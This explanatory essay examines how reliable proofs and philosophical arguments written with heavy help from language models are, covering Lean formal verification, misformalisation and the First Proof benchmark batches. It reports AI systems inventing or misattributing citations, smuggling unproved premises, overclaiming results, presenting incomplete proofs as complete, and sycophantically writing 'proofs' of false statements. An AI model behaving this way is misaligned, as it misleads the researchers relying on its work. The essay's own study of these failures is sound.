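# How reliable are proofs and philosophical arguments written with heavy help from language models?

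## What makes an argument reliable, and how one fails

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by training on large amounts of text. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers now use them to write arguments. An *AI-assisted argument* is any proof or philosophical argument for which a language model supplied the main idea, many of the steps, or most of the text.

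Some of these arguments have settled famous problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for how the prime numbers thin out. He produced it with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Users and developers of Lean, the checking software, spent the next day testing the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof as correct. Ten weeks earlier OpenAI had announced a solution to Navier–Stokes, which Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the day after the announcement, lists as one of the Millennium problems. The result concerns "blowup with forcing", meaning that a smooth fluid flow can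 break down in finite time under an outside force.

AI can prove hard theorems, but the same kind of system also writes a great many unsound arguments in equally assured prose. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, which tested AI models on ten unpublished research problems. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt put the models' combined score at maybe eight out of ten, and added that they "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Output has grown since. One OpenAI release in October 2026 contained 722 mathematics papers, by the count in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. Alpöge published no prose version of the Riemann proof, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the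 AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one would run to about 60,000 pages. Experts can't read that fast, so they need a way to tell sound arguments from unsound ones without going through every line.

### Validity and soundness

Logicians distinguish between valid and sound arguments. An argument is *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are also true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid, but it is unsound because both premises are false.

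A checker therefore has to examine both the inferences and the starting points, and checking one doesn't help with the other. Someone who follows every inference in a proof and finds no mistake has shown that the proof is valid, but its starting points could still be false.

An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. If a model's proof of a conjecture fails, the conjecture remains neither proved nor refuted. The same holds for philosophical theses.

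Ordinary language makes an argument harder to assess because a sentence can hide its logical form. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" may mean that they are paying a visit to some dignitaries, or that they are dignitaries who are visiting. If we add the premise that visiting dignitaries is always boring, it follows that the royal couple are doing something boring, but only on the first reading. Logicians built artificial languages largely to avoid such ambiguity, and the languages computers now use to check mathematics are descended from them.

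### Prose proofs and formal proofs

Nearly all mathematics is written as *prose proofs*, which use ordinary mathematical language and leave many steps to the reader. That works as long as the author could supply the missing steps if asked. A *formal proof* includes every step. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking.

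The most popular program for this among mathematicians is Lean, a *proof assistant*, which combines a language for writing formal proofs with software that checks them. The checking is done by the *kernel*, a small component that, according to Lean's reference manual, only checks fully detailed proofs. The rest of Lean helps people and models build proofs and may contain bugs, but every proof built with it must still pass the kernel's check.

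Until recently, this certainty required an enormous amount of human labour. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years. *Autoformalisation*, in which an AI system translates prose mathematics into a formal language, changed that within about a year. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days to generate.

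The kernel checks a proof of the *formal statement*, the theorem as someone has encoded it in Lean, and the encoding can be wrong. Lean's manual warns users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If someone writes it in Lean for all "natural numbers", the software accepts it as well-formed. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

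Such a mismatch is called *misformalisation*. This one would do little damage, since the kernel would reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A formal statement that is true but much easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because the file compiles even though the theorem remains unproved.

### Arguments that no program can check

A *conceptual argument* addresses questions about definitions, values or possibilities that calculation and experiment cannot settle. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm the person who dies, because harm requires someone to undergo it and the dead person no longer exists. A few lines of Lean could encode this argument, and Lean's kernel would accept the inference. That would not settle the dispute, which is over what counts as harm.

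Philosophical arguments have no agreed checker, and they may have no agreed definitions either. A student can look up what "converges" means, but two philosophers who disagree about what "harm" means can't settle it that way, because the definition is what they are arguing about. Even small inferences have some of the same difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians disagree about why "Juan is not married" seems to follow from "Juan is a bachelor". Some find an unstated premise in the argument, while others unpack the definition of "bachelor". The choice makes no difference in that case, but it can matter a good deal when an argument uses words like "agent", "goal" or "consent".

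*Alignment theory* uses theorems and conceptual arguments, often in the same paper, to study whether AI systems will do what people intend. A theorem in this field may be correct even though the definition it starts from captures little of what people meant by the word being defined.

### How much the model did

In an argument "written with AI", the model may have polished a finished text, filled in steps that the author sketched, supplied the central idea, or done everything from the bare question onwards. The risks differ from case to case. If the model only polished the text, the author has already worked through the reasoning, and the main risk is that the model dropped a condition while smoothing a sentence. If it filled in steps, the connections between those steps and the rest of the argument need checking. If it did everything, there may be no one who has understood the argument and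 can answer questions about it.

Several scales of this kind exist. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, puts "AI as Research Associate" at the top. At that level, the human brings an idea and a plan, the AI system works through it and writes a report, and the human verifies the result and decides what merits publication. Other work has given AI a larger role. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a research question into a complete proof with no human guidance along the way. It also mentions OpenAI manuscripts on problems that Paul Erdős left open, whose authors credit the proofs to the company's models and describe the human part as digesting and polishing.

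Who wrote an argument and who checked it are separate matters. The five levels in *AutoResearch AI* (2026) track both who does the work and who has the authority to validate the result. Alpöge's Riemann proof shows why it makes sense to track authorship and checking separately. The model's contribution could hardly be larger, yet few theorems have had so many independent checks in so short a time. By contrast, a paper in which a model only "helped with some lemmas" may not have been checked at all.

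Reviewers use models too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, label reviews as human-authored, human-authored with AI assistance, or AI-led and then independently checked and adopted by a person. (Their own article discloses AI help with its writing and checking.)

### Three things to compare

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish three things that announcements tend to conflate and that a reviewer has to compare: the proposition encoded in Lean, the theorem the paper states and argues for, and the broader achievement someone attributes to it.

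A Lean proposition matches a published theorem only if the two mean the same thing. One paper in OpenAI's October release claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena calls that already impressive, but it isn't the conjecture, and OpenAI never claimed it was. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would misunderstand what the kernel had checked.

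No proof assistant can help judge whether the published theorem amounts to the advertised achievement, which is a looser question about scope, novelty and credit. The ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 included lower bounds on how hard it is to compute the permanent, a quantity derived from a square table of numbers. The reviewers in the Sienickis' audit thought the proofs very probably correct but had reservations about the claim to originality, since the general methods already existed and only their application to the permanent was new.

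Conceptual arguments have no Lean file, which leaves two objects: the thesis that the argument supports and the thesis that the abstract announces.

### One false theorem and several ways to prove it

The usual failures are easiest to see in a simple claim: *every increasing sequence of real numbers converges*. "Increasing" means each term is at least as large as the one before. "Converges" means there is a number L such that the terms get and stay as close to L as anyone likes; in symbols, for every ε > 0 there is an N such that |aₙ − L| < ε for all n ≥ N.

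The claim is false, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, … increases without approaching any number. The claim becomes true if the sequence is also *bounded*, meaning that some fixed number M is at least as large as every term. To prove this, let L be the least upper bound of the terms, which exists because every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least one. Take any ε > 0. Since L − ε is less than L, it is not an upper bound, so some term a_N exceeds it. Every later term is at least a_N and at most L, so all of them lie within ε of L.

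A bad proof of the false claim can keep almost all of that paragraph.

An argument might contain a *false step*, such as "For every n, the term aₙ is an upper bound for the first n terms. Hence the sequence is bounded." The first sentence is true, but the second doesn't follow from it, because the bound changes with n and a bounded sequence must have a single bound M for all its terms. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes a similar error in research proofs, the local-to-global gap, where each piece of the argument holds locally but nothing shows that the pieces fit together.

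An argument might also contain a *smuggled premise*: "By a standard result, an increasing sequence of real numbers has a least upper bound." This is false for unbounded sequences, but "by a standard result" implies that someone has already checked it, and the sentence gives no inference to test. The steps that follow are valid but rest on a false premise. An and colleagues found that models often write "clearly" at exactly the difficult step, while proving routine lemmas at length. A subtler version avoids such phrases and cites a real theorem: "By the monotone convergence theorem, the sequence converges." The theorem requires a bounded sequence, so to catch the error a reader must know that condition and check whether the sequence meets it.

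In a *changed question*, the proof establishes a different theorem from the one it claims. Suppose it opens with "Let (aₙ) be an increasing sequence with upper bound M" and ends with "This proves that every increasing sequence converges." The argument is sound up to its last line, but it proves only that bounded increasing sequences converge. An and colleagues list several ways in which models change the question, including strengthening an assumption, weakening the conclusion and altering a quantifier. They counter this by comparing the problem statement word for word with the original. That is a good test, but I would not expect it to catch a proof that lets infinity count as a limit without saying so, because this makes the statement true by changing the meaning of "converges" and leaves the wording the same.

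An *invented citation* supports the claim with a numbered theorem from a paper that does not exist or does not contain it. This is the easiest failure to expose, because anyone with access to a library can check. A milder form is the overstated citation, which presents a real result as stronger than it is, for example by dropping the word "bounded" from a textbook theorem. Scientific American reports that models do this with the research literature.

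In an *overclaim*, the mathematics is correct but is described as proving more than it does. The paper states and proves only the bounded case, but its abstract includes the claim that it "settles the convergence of increasing sequences". Only the description needs correcting, but it is the part most people will read.

These categories overlap, and other researchers use different ones. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) classified incorrect proofs written by several models and put most of them in four groups: logical violation, hidden assumption, vague argument and incomplete proof. The proportions were similar across models and changed little with problem difficulty.

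None of the bad proofs above reads worse than the good one, and they share most of its sentences. In *AI in math* (Vels, 2026), Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven, describes "a strong temptation to trust a well-formulated text". With human authors, that temptation had some basis, since a person who could write fluently about least upper bounds usually understood them, but fluency is much weaker evidence when the text comes from a language model.

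Sienicki and Sienicki use four terms for the results of a review. A reader who answers the false theorem with 1, 2, 3, … has found a *confirmed error*. One who asks why a least upper bound should exist, and gets no answer, has found an *unresolved gap*. If the paper had assumed throughout that the sequence was bounded and only failed to say so, the problem would be an *expository omission*, which the author could fix without changing the claim. A reader who checked only the final paragraph, the one with ε and N, has done an *incomplete verification*, even though every line of that paragraph is correct. If that reader then approves the whole proof, the result is a *false pass*, which means that a reviewer, human or machine, has accepted a wrong argument.

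## Controlled tests of AI-written proofs

Companies choose which results to announce, so we can't tell from their announcements how often models make these errors. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a similar complaint by Terence Tao in *FrontierMath Erdős*. In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that people publish their successes but not their failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. Readers also seldom learn what the attempts cost, how far mathematicians steered the model, or how much of the answer was already in the literature.

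A controlled test removes most of these doubts. The organisers choose the problems beforehand, run every system under the same conditions and mark every answer. When the answers are prose proofs, specialists in each field have to spend several days marking them, which is why so few tests of this kind exist.

### The pilot round of First Proof

First Proof began as an informal trial in February 2026, when Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that had come up in their own research (*First Proof*, 2026). Each had a proof of at most five pages that had never appeared in print or online. Anyone could work on the questions for a week, after which the organisers released their own proofs and mathematicians discussed the AI-written ones on a message board, without formal grading.

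The organisers mainly learned how hard grading would be. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, they found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and often couldn't tell how much a mathematician had guided the model. Scientific American describes outside submissions that seem to have come from week-long dialogues, although the rules forbade human mathematical input. The companies' internal efforts also did far better than their public models. Litt's estimate of eight out of ten therefore combines results from public and private systems, with an unknown amount of human help, and can't be used as the success rate of any one system.

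*First Proof Solutions and Comments* reviews the pilot round. In it, the mathematicians who had posed the questions give their own proofs and discuss the best answers from publicly available systems. They knew exactly where the difficulty in each problem lay, so they could see whether a model had dealt with it or avoided it.

### Four failure modes and a small audit

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee sorted the errors in these post-mortems into four kinds, each with a case that shows it clearly.

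Martin Hairer's question concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. Hairer asked whether shifting every field by a fixed function gives an *equivalent* distribution, meaning one that assigns probability zero to exactly the same events. It does not, because the original and shifted distributions are concentrated on sets that don't overlap. The model answered yes because it assumed that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to a simpler one called the Gaussian free field. That is false in three dimensions, but the model called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and gave no source. Everything after that assumption followed correctly, so the argument was valid but unsound.

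The model answered a different question from the one Lauren Williams asked. She wanted a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, with a prescribed long-run distribution. The model gave her Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method that uses the target distribution itself to set the rates of those moves, although she had explicitly ruled out that kind of trivial solution. In other runs, it replaced the polynomials named in the question with a better-known family and solved the problem for those instead.

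Several runs on Andrew Blumberg's algebraic topology question attributed nonexistent lemmas to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and at least one seems to have made up an entire paper.

Mohammed Abouzaid's question, in symplectic geometry, concerned smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. The model correctly proved that one can smooth the surface near each corner. It then moved each corner's neighbourhood into a standard position, but never checked that these moves agree where neighbourhoods overlap. Abouzaid considered this an especially insidious gap because the proof looks complete. (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also mention an answer to a question of Daniel Spielman's that stated a correct bound and followed it with a vague sketch. They file it, a little awkwardly, with Abouzaid's case.)

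To study two of these failures more closely, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs: three for Hairer's question, three for Blumberg's and two for Paul Nelson's question in representation theory. None succeeded. An automatic checker extracted 22 citations and matched 16 of them to papers. The results for the other six were inconclusive, and the authors did not confirm any as fabricated. One author read the proofs by hand and found at least one smuggled premise in each.

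They also tried to detect smuggled premises automatically. Their tool searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "clearly" and passed each sentence it found to a second model, which judged whether the claim was important and unsupported. All five sentences the second model flagged did contain smuggled premises, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The other four proofs contained none of these phrases. In one of them, Flash had applied a real theorem in a setting where it does not hold, the same kind of mistake as citing the monotone convergence theorem for an unbounded sequence.

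Eight proofs is a tiny sample, and Flash was a weaker model than those the First Proof team had tried, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. A bigger problem is that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee picked these three questions because the post-mortems had already linked them to smuggled premises or invented citations, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weak evidence of how common smuggled premises are elsewhere. The citation checker was also lenient, and in one case it accepted a reference because a paper on gravitational waves had an author with the same surname. The test still supports a narrower point about remedies. Giving models access to the literature, as many people have proposed to stop them inventing sources, does nothing about a false claim for which the model cites no source.

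### The second batch: 39 solutions and 30 referees

The organisers ran everything in the second batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems from different fields, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Every system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions, without human help. *Nature* called the second batch the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

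Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working from a single prompt. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times, split up the problem and check the results. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) also relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Thirty referees then met at Harvard. Each solution was labelled with an animal's name instead of its system's name, and two or three specialists read it and recommended one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The organisers told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without showing anyone the correction. The top two grades count as a pass.

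| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | minor | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | no solution | flawless | flawless | reject |
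| 7. Combinatorial topology | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
| 8. Matroids | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major | reject | major | reject |
| **Passed** | 6 of 9 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| **Cost** | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, but only 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Excluding Momus raises the figure to 16 out of 29, or 55 per cent. Its developers reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four calls. ProofCouncil has no solution to Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's side, and the organisers think its solution would plausibly have earned the top grade.

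The referees split between pass and fail on only one of the 39 solutions, UCLA's counterexample for Problem 7, where one of three wanted major revisions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which describes another AI system, lists every individual recommendation. The referees could ask each other for mathematical clarification, so their judgements weren't wholly independent. Even so, specialists given a couple of days and a clear question can evidently tell sound proofs of this length from unsound ones.

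Passing depended almost entirely on the mathematics, because the organisers told referees to rate any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. For Problem 2, Richard Schwartz had asked for a variant of his own theorem on how short a paper Möbius band can be. Three systems solved it by translating his published proof, and all three passed. ProofCouncil followed parts of the proof line by line, down to the labels T, B, D and H, without citing him. The organisers remark that a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this at once.

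By contrast, all three referees graded ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 essentially flawless. The problem was to determine whether a certain randomly driven heat equation has at most one steady-state distribution. ProofCouncil proved that it does, using a different approach from the human authors, and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

### Where the failed proofs broke

The referees repeatedly complained that the systems explained the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but rushed through the hardest step. UCLA's system, for example, justified a trivial rearrangement of three terms in its solution to Problem 9. For the hardest step, the systems sometimes wrote that it followed from "standard arguments" or cited a paper that didn't contain the claim. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 is clear until the crucial point, where it gives one vague paragraph and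 cites several important works that are irrelevant to the claim.

This pattern makes review harder than randomly scattered mistakes would. Most of the text is careful, correct algebra, so a referee who samples a few passages will mostly see that. The pattern also suggests that a referee could save time by finding the difficult part of the proof and going straight to it.

Problem 3 illustrates this, and its easy part needs no specialist knowledge. Some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each weight has its own coin, which lands heads with probability p. The total is the sum of the weights whose coins land heads when each is tossed once. The problem is to find every p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

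Two equal weights rule out every p between 1/2 and 1, because the total reaches p only if both coins land heads, which has probability p², less than p. Three equal weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, because the total reaches p only with two or three heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, also less than p in this range. The cases p = 1/2 and p = 1 are elementary, so only p up to 1/3 remains.

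All the difficulty is in that remaining range. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving it all the way to 1/3 may be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ChatGPT and the UCLA system tried to prove it for the whole range, and both based their proofs on two lemmas credited to papers that don't contain them. The referees found an explicit counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas and noticed that even a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's would be an open conjecture. ProofCouncil, which claimed far less, passed with a proof for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6.

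A reader who knew that the case below 1/3 was hard would have gone straight to those lemmas. The rest of ChatGPT's argument appears to be correct.

No system came near to solving Problem 4, and each failed in a different way. ChatGPT deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It attributed that theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who wrote the problem, but the theorem isn't in the paper. UCLA's system proved a weaker result that follows from standard facts. Momus wrote down two inequalities that can't hold for boxes of every size, because enlarging the boxes by a factor c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. ProofCouncil made real progress, reduced the rest to a complicated inequality, and stated clearly that it had not proved the theorem.

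ProofCouncil's kind of failure is by far the least harmful to someone who wants to use the result. According to the organisers' summaries, at least five of the 22 failed solutions include an admission that the proof is incomplete. One of these, from Momus, opens with the admission but is then mostly written as though the proof were finished. The prompt may discourage such admissions. OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to "not return until a complete proof is achieved", which leaves no room for a partial answer.

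ChatGPT's attempt at Problem 5 is the most worrying failure. ChatGPT presented the proof as complete and unconditional. The argument needed a certain property to hold from every starting point, but the theorem ChatGPT cited guarantees it only from *almost* every one, which allows exceptions of total probability zero. ChatGPT had called this property the key point of the proof. The organisers say a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error.

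Cases like these are hard to classify as either invented citations or unjustified premises, because the paper exists and the theorem may exist, but neither supports the step the proof depends on. Software that looks up titles and authors will accept such a reference. The harnesses tried to check their citations, but the referees still flagged missing or faulty references in more than half of the 39 solutions.

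### The third batch

Results improved sharply within four months. First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten new problems in the third batch, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, queried directly, had solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages, and thirty reviewers again judged anonymised solutions, this time scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

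The organisers also changed the incentives. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct, so a wrong proof could lose points while a blank lost none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, a set of proof-writing instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the problems. It got three of the remaining five right. Declining avoided some penalties, but the proofs it submitted were no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's. That comparison is very weak because Siege submitted only five proofs. MerLean, a harness on OpenAI models, solved four problems.

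For the first time, one entrant in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The entrant, Humanize, was built on Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its solutions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. Reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. A university that can't send unpublished work to a commercial provider would have had to use a similar system.

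Citations and writing improved less than the mathematics. Reviewers found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition. A proof that is hard to read takes the next person hours to follow, even if it is correct. Poor writing also makes a reader with less time than the First Proof referees had more likely to accept a flawed proof.

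Extra computation produced some of the gains, but not reliably. On the nine comparable problems in the second batch, *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports six solved at about $350 each, against four for a single GPT-5.5 Pro query at about $12. Over the whole batch, UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as that single-query baseline and passed the same number of problems. In the third batch, ProofCouncil's nine solutions cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's seven cost $36.

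### Olympiad problems and classical theorems

Mathematics contests also provide fresh problems and expert graders. In the spring of 2025, human experts marked models' solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad for the study *Proof or Bluff?*, and all but one model scored below 5 per cent. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a system trained from the open Nemotron models earned 30 of 42 points from the official graders, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

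*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes that system, also shows why the human graders mattered. The official graders gave full marks on four problems but only one point on each of the other two, even though model-based evaluations had given credit to both of those proofs. Humanize's score of zero a few months later suggests that gold-medal performance doesn't carry over to research, although the two systems used different open models.

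Models also make mistakes on material that mathematicians settled long ago. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), researchers asked Anthropic's Opus to prove classical propositions in three separate runs. An AI judge flagged 29 proofs as wrong, and two mathematically trained experts upheld 26 of those verdicts. On two propositions, the judge had compared Opus's proof with a longer human one, by Heath, and penalised it for omitting a case about cubes. The propositions concerned only squares, so Opus had proved what they stated. The experts checked only the flagged proofs for errors, so their review could reveal false alarms like these but not errors that the judge had missed.

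### Asking for a proof of something false

Most tests use true statements, so they can't show what a model does when no proof exists. Researchers often ask for a proof of a lemma they only hope is true. If the lemma is false, a model that always complies will give them an invalid proof.

*BrokenMath*, a benchmark that Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev published in October 2025, tests whether models will try to prove false statements. The researchers altered problems from recent competitions to make them false, had experts review the changes and asked models for proofs. A model should point out the error. For example, if asked to prove that every increasing sequence converges, it should answer that 1, 2, 3, 4, … does not. GPT-5, the best model at the time, produced a "proof" about 29 per cent of the time. The researchers call this sycophancy, because the model goes along with what the user appears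 to believe. Another language model did the grading, so the percentage is less reliable than a First Proof grade, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times.

The second batch of First Proof contains some more recent evidence, though it wasn't designed for this purpose. Four of its problems left the answer open, with wording such as "Prove or disprove". Problem 7 asked whether a certain space is contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point. The people who posed it had hoped for a positive result and spent two or three hours trying to extend an earlier proof before they looked for a counterexample. All four systems found a counterexample. The organisers' summaries of the 16 answers to these four problems mention only two attempts to prove the wrong answer, both by Momus.

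That is encouraging, but an open question such as "Is this space contractible?" is an easier test of honesty than those in *BrokenMath*, because it doesn't reveal which answer the user expects. Users often write requests that do, such as "Prove that this space is contractible." Until someone reruns the *BrokenMath* design on current models with expert graders, it is sensible to ask the question neutrally, or to ask for a proof and a refutation in separate sessions.

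A related test, *FaithformBench* (2026), examines whether autoformalisation, the translation of written mathematics into formal language, keeps the meaning of an argument. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-driven formal mathematics, draws a troubling result from it: a system can turn an invalid argument into a formal statement that is provable but no longer means the same thing. The user's mistake then goes unchallenged, even though the output compiles.

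### How far ten problems can carry a conclusion

Ten problems is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from a large pool, GPT-6 Astra's score of seven would be consistent with any true success rate from about 35 to 93 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's score of five in June would be consistent with any rate from about 19 to 81 per cent. The rise from five to seven could therefore be luck, although much other evidence shows that models improved over those months. A score of zero or nine out of ten is more informative.

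For First Proof's second batch, the organisers first tried each candidate problem on several of the best models they could query privately, with a 30-minute limit, and none of those models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. This filter removed the easy lemmas that make up much of a mathematician's daily work, so the pass rate was lower than a typical user would see. But every problem also had a short, known solution, which pushed the rate up. Adamczewski and Bloom instead selected 68 of Paul Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, and accepted only answers that Lean could check. With a budget of $300 a problem, GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of ten problems for First Proof, solved 3 per cent of these, or about two, and the other four models solved none.

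Neither figure measures the reliability of GPT-6 Astra alone. Jiang and colleagues, many of whom also built UCLA's entry, argue that evaluations should cover the whole workflow, including the model version, tools, budget and any human intervention. Results from the second batch of First Proof support this view. ProofCouncil, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness all used the same underlying model, but only ProofCouncil solved problems 3 and 5.

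The share of confident proofs that are wrong is more useful to a reviewer than a benchmark score, which doesn't measure it directly. A system that solves five problems and leaves five blank gets the same score as one that solves five and writes plausible but wrong proofs for the rest, though the second is far more dangerous to rely on. The negative marks in the third batch partly distinguish these two cases.

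Each set of problems is a proper test only once. After the organisers publish the solutions, later models may be trained on them, and developers can run the test themselves under their own rules. The team behind a system called Ansatz did so with the second batch in September, three months after publication, and counted ten passes out of ten. They blocked web access and kept the answers out of the solving sessions. But one of the ten was a partial result, another came after an operator intervened, and language models rather than referees assessed the work. In a variant where the proving agents reviewed their own steps, they rejected 3 of 831, and a fresh reviewer later rejected the solution to one of the seven problems they had counted as solved. Ansatz may well be a strong system, but its ten passes aren't directly comparable with ProofCouncil's six.

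New models arrive faster than anyone can grade them, so percentages from any one batch go out of date quickly. First Proof used GPT 5.2 Pro in its pilot round, GPT-5.5 Pro in its June batch and GPT-6 Astra in its October batch, all within eight months. The referees' descriptions of how proofs fail may stay useful longer, since the reports on both early batches describe proofs that overlook the hard step and citations that don't support the sentences they're attached to. First Proof plans its fourth batch for the first half of January 2027, and will test open-weight and frontier systems separately to find out how the open-weight ones fail.

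## What a machine-checked proof does and does not guarantee

First Proof needed thirty specialists to grade 39 short proofs. Lean's kernel can check a formal proof without a specialist, and fluent wording does not affect the result. A formal proof therefore removes the slowest part of refereeing. Someone still has to work out what the proof proves, and most known problems with machine-checked mathematics arise at that step.

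### From the problem to the announcement

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the process of producing a checked result into five steps: someone states a problem in prose, someone translates it into a formal statement, a model writes a formal proof, the kernel checks the proof, and someone announces the result. The paper is about benchmarks, the problem sets on which developers test theorem-proving models, but research follows much the same steps. The kernel's guarantee covers only the fourth step.

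A machine-checked proof does not guarantee that the original prose problem is correct. ProverBench, one of the benchmarks they studied, has an exercise about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy in whole numbers. It defines u as y − 2x and gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For n = 1 this makes x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The exercise has swapped x and u in the solution, so a faithful translation into Lean would also be false.

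Lean checks the grammar of a formal statement. Every symbol must have a meaning, for example, and a number can't be added to a set. Some grammatical errors still get through, because Lean's default settings turn certain undeclared symbols into extra variables instead of reporting an error. If a model mistypes a name, the file may compile with a different meaning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this setting off.

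Nobody has to trust the model that writes a formal proof, because the kernel's result is the same whether the model guessed or tried thousands of variants. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, quotes David Hilbert's definition of proof from about a century ago as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Lean's rules are richer than Hilbert's, but a proof that passes the kernel gives the same kind of assurance, that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms.

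That assurance depends on the axioms being sound and the kernel being correct. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. One allows a proof to pick an element from any non-empty collection, another makes equivalent statements equal, and the third lets a proof merge equivalent objects into one. Few mathematicians would object to any of them. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough to study closely, and programmers have written independent kernels that can recheck a finished proof.

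The announcement is outside the guarantee again, so the reader still has to compare it with the formal statement.

### An audit of five benchmarks

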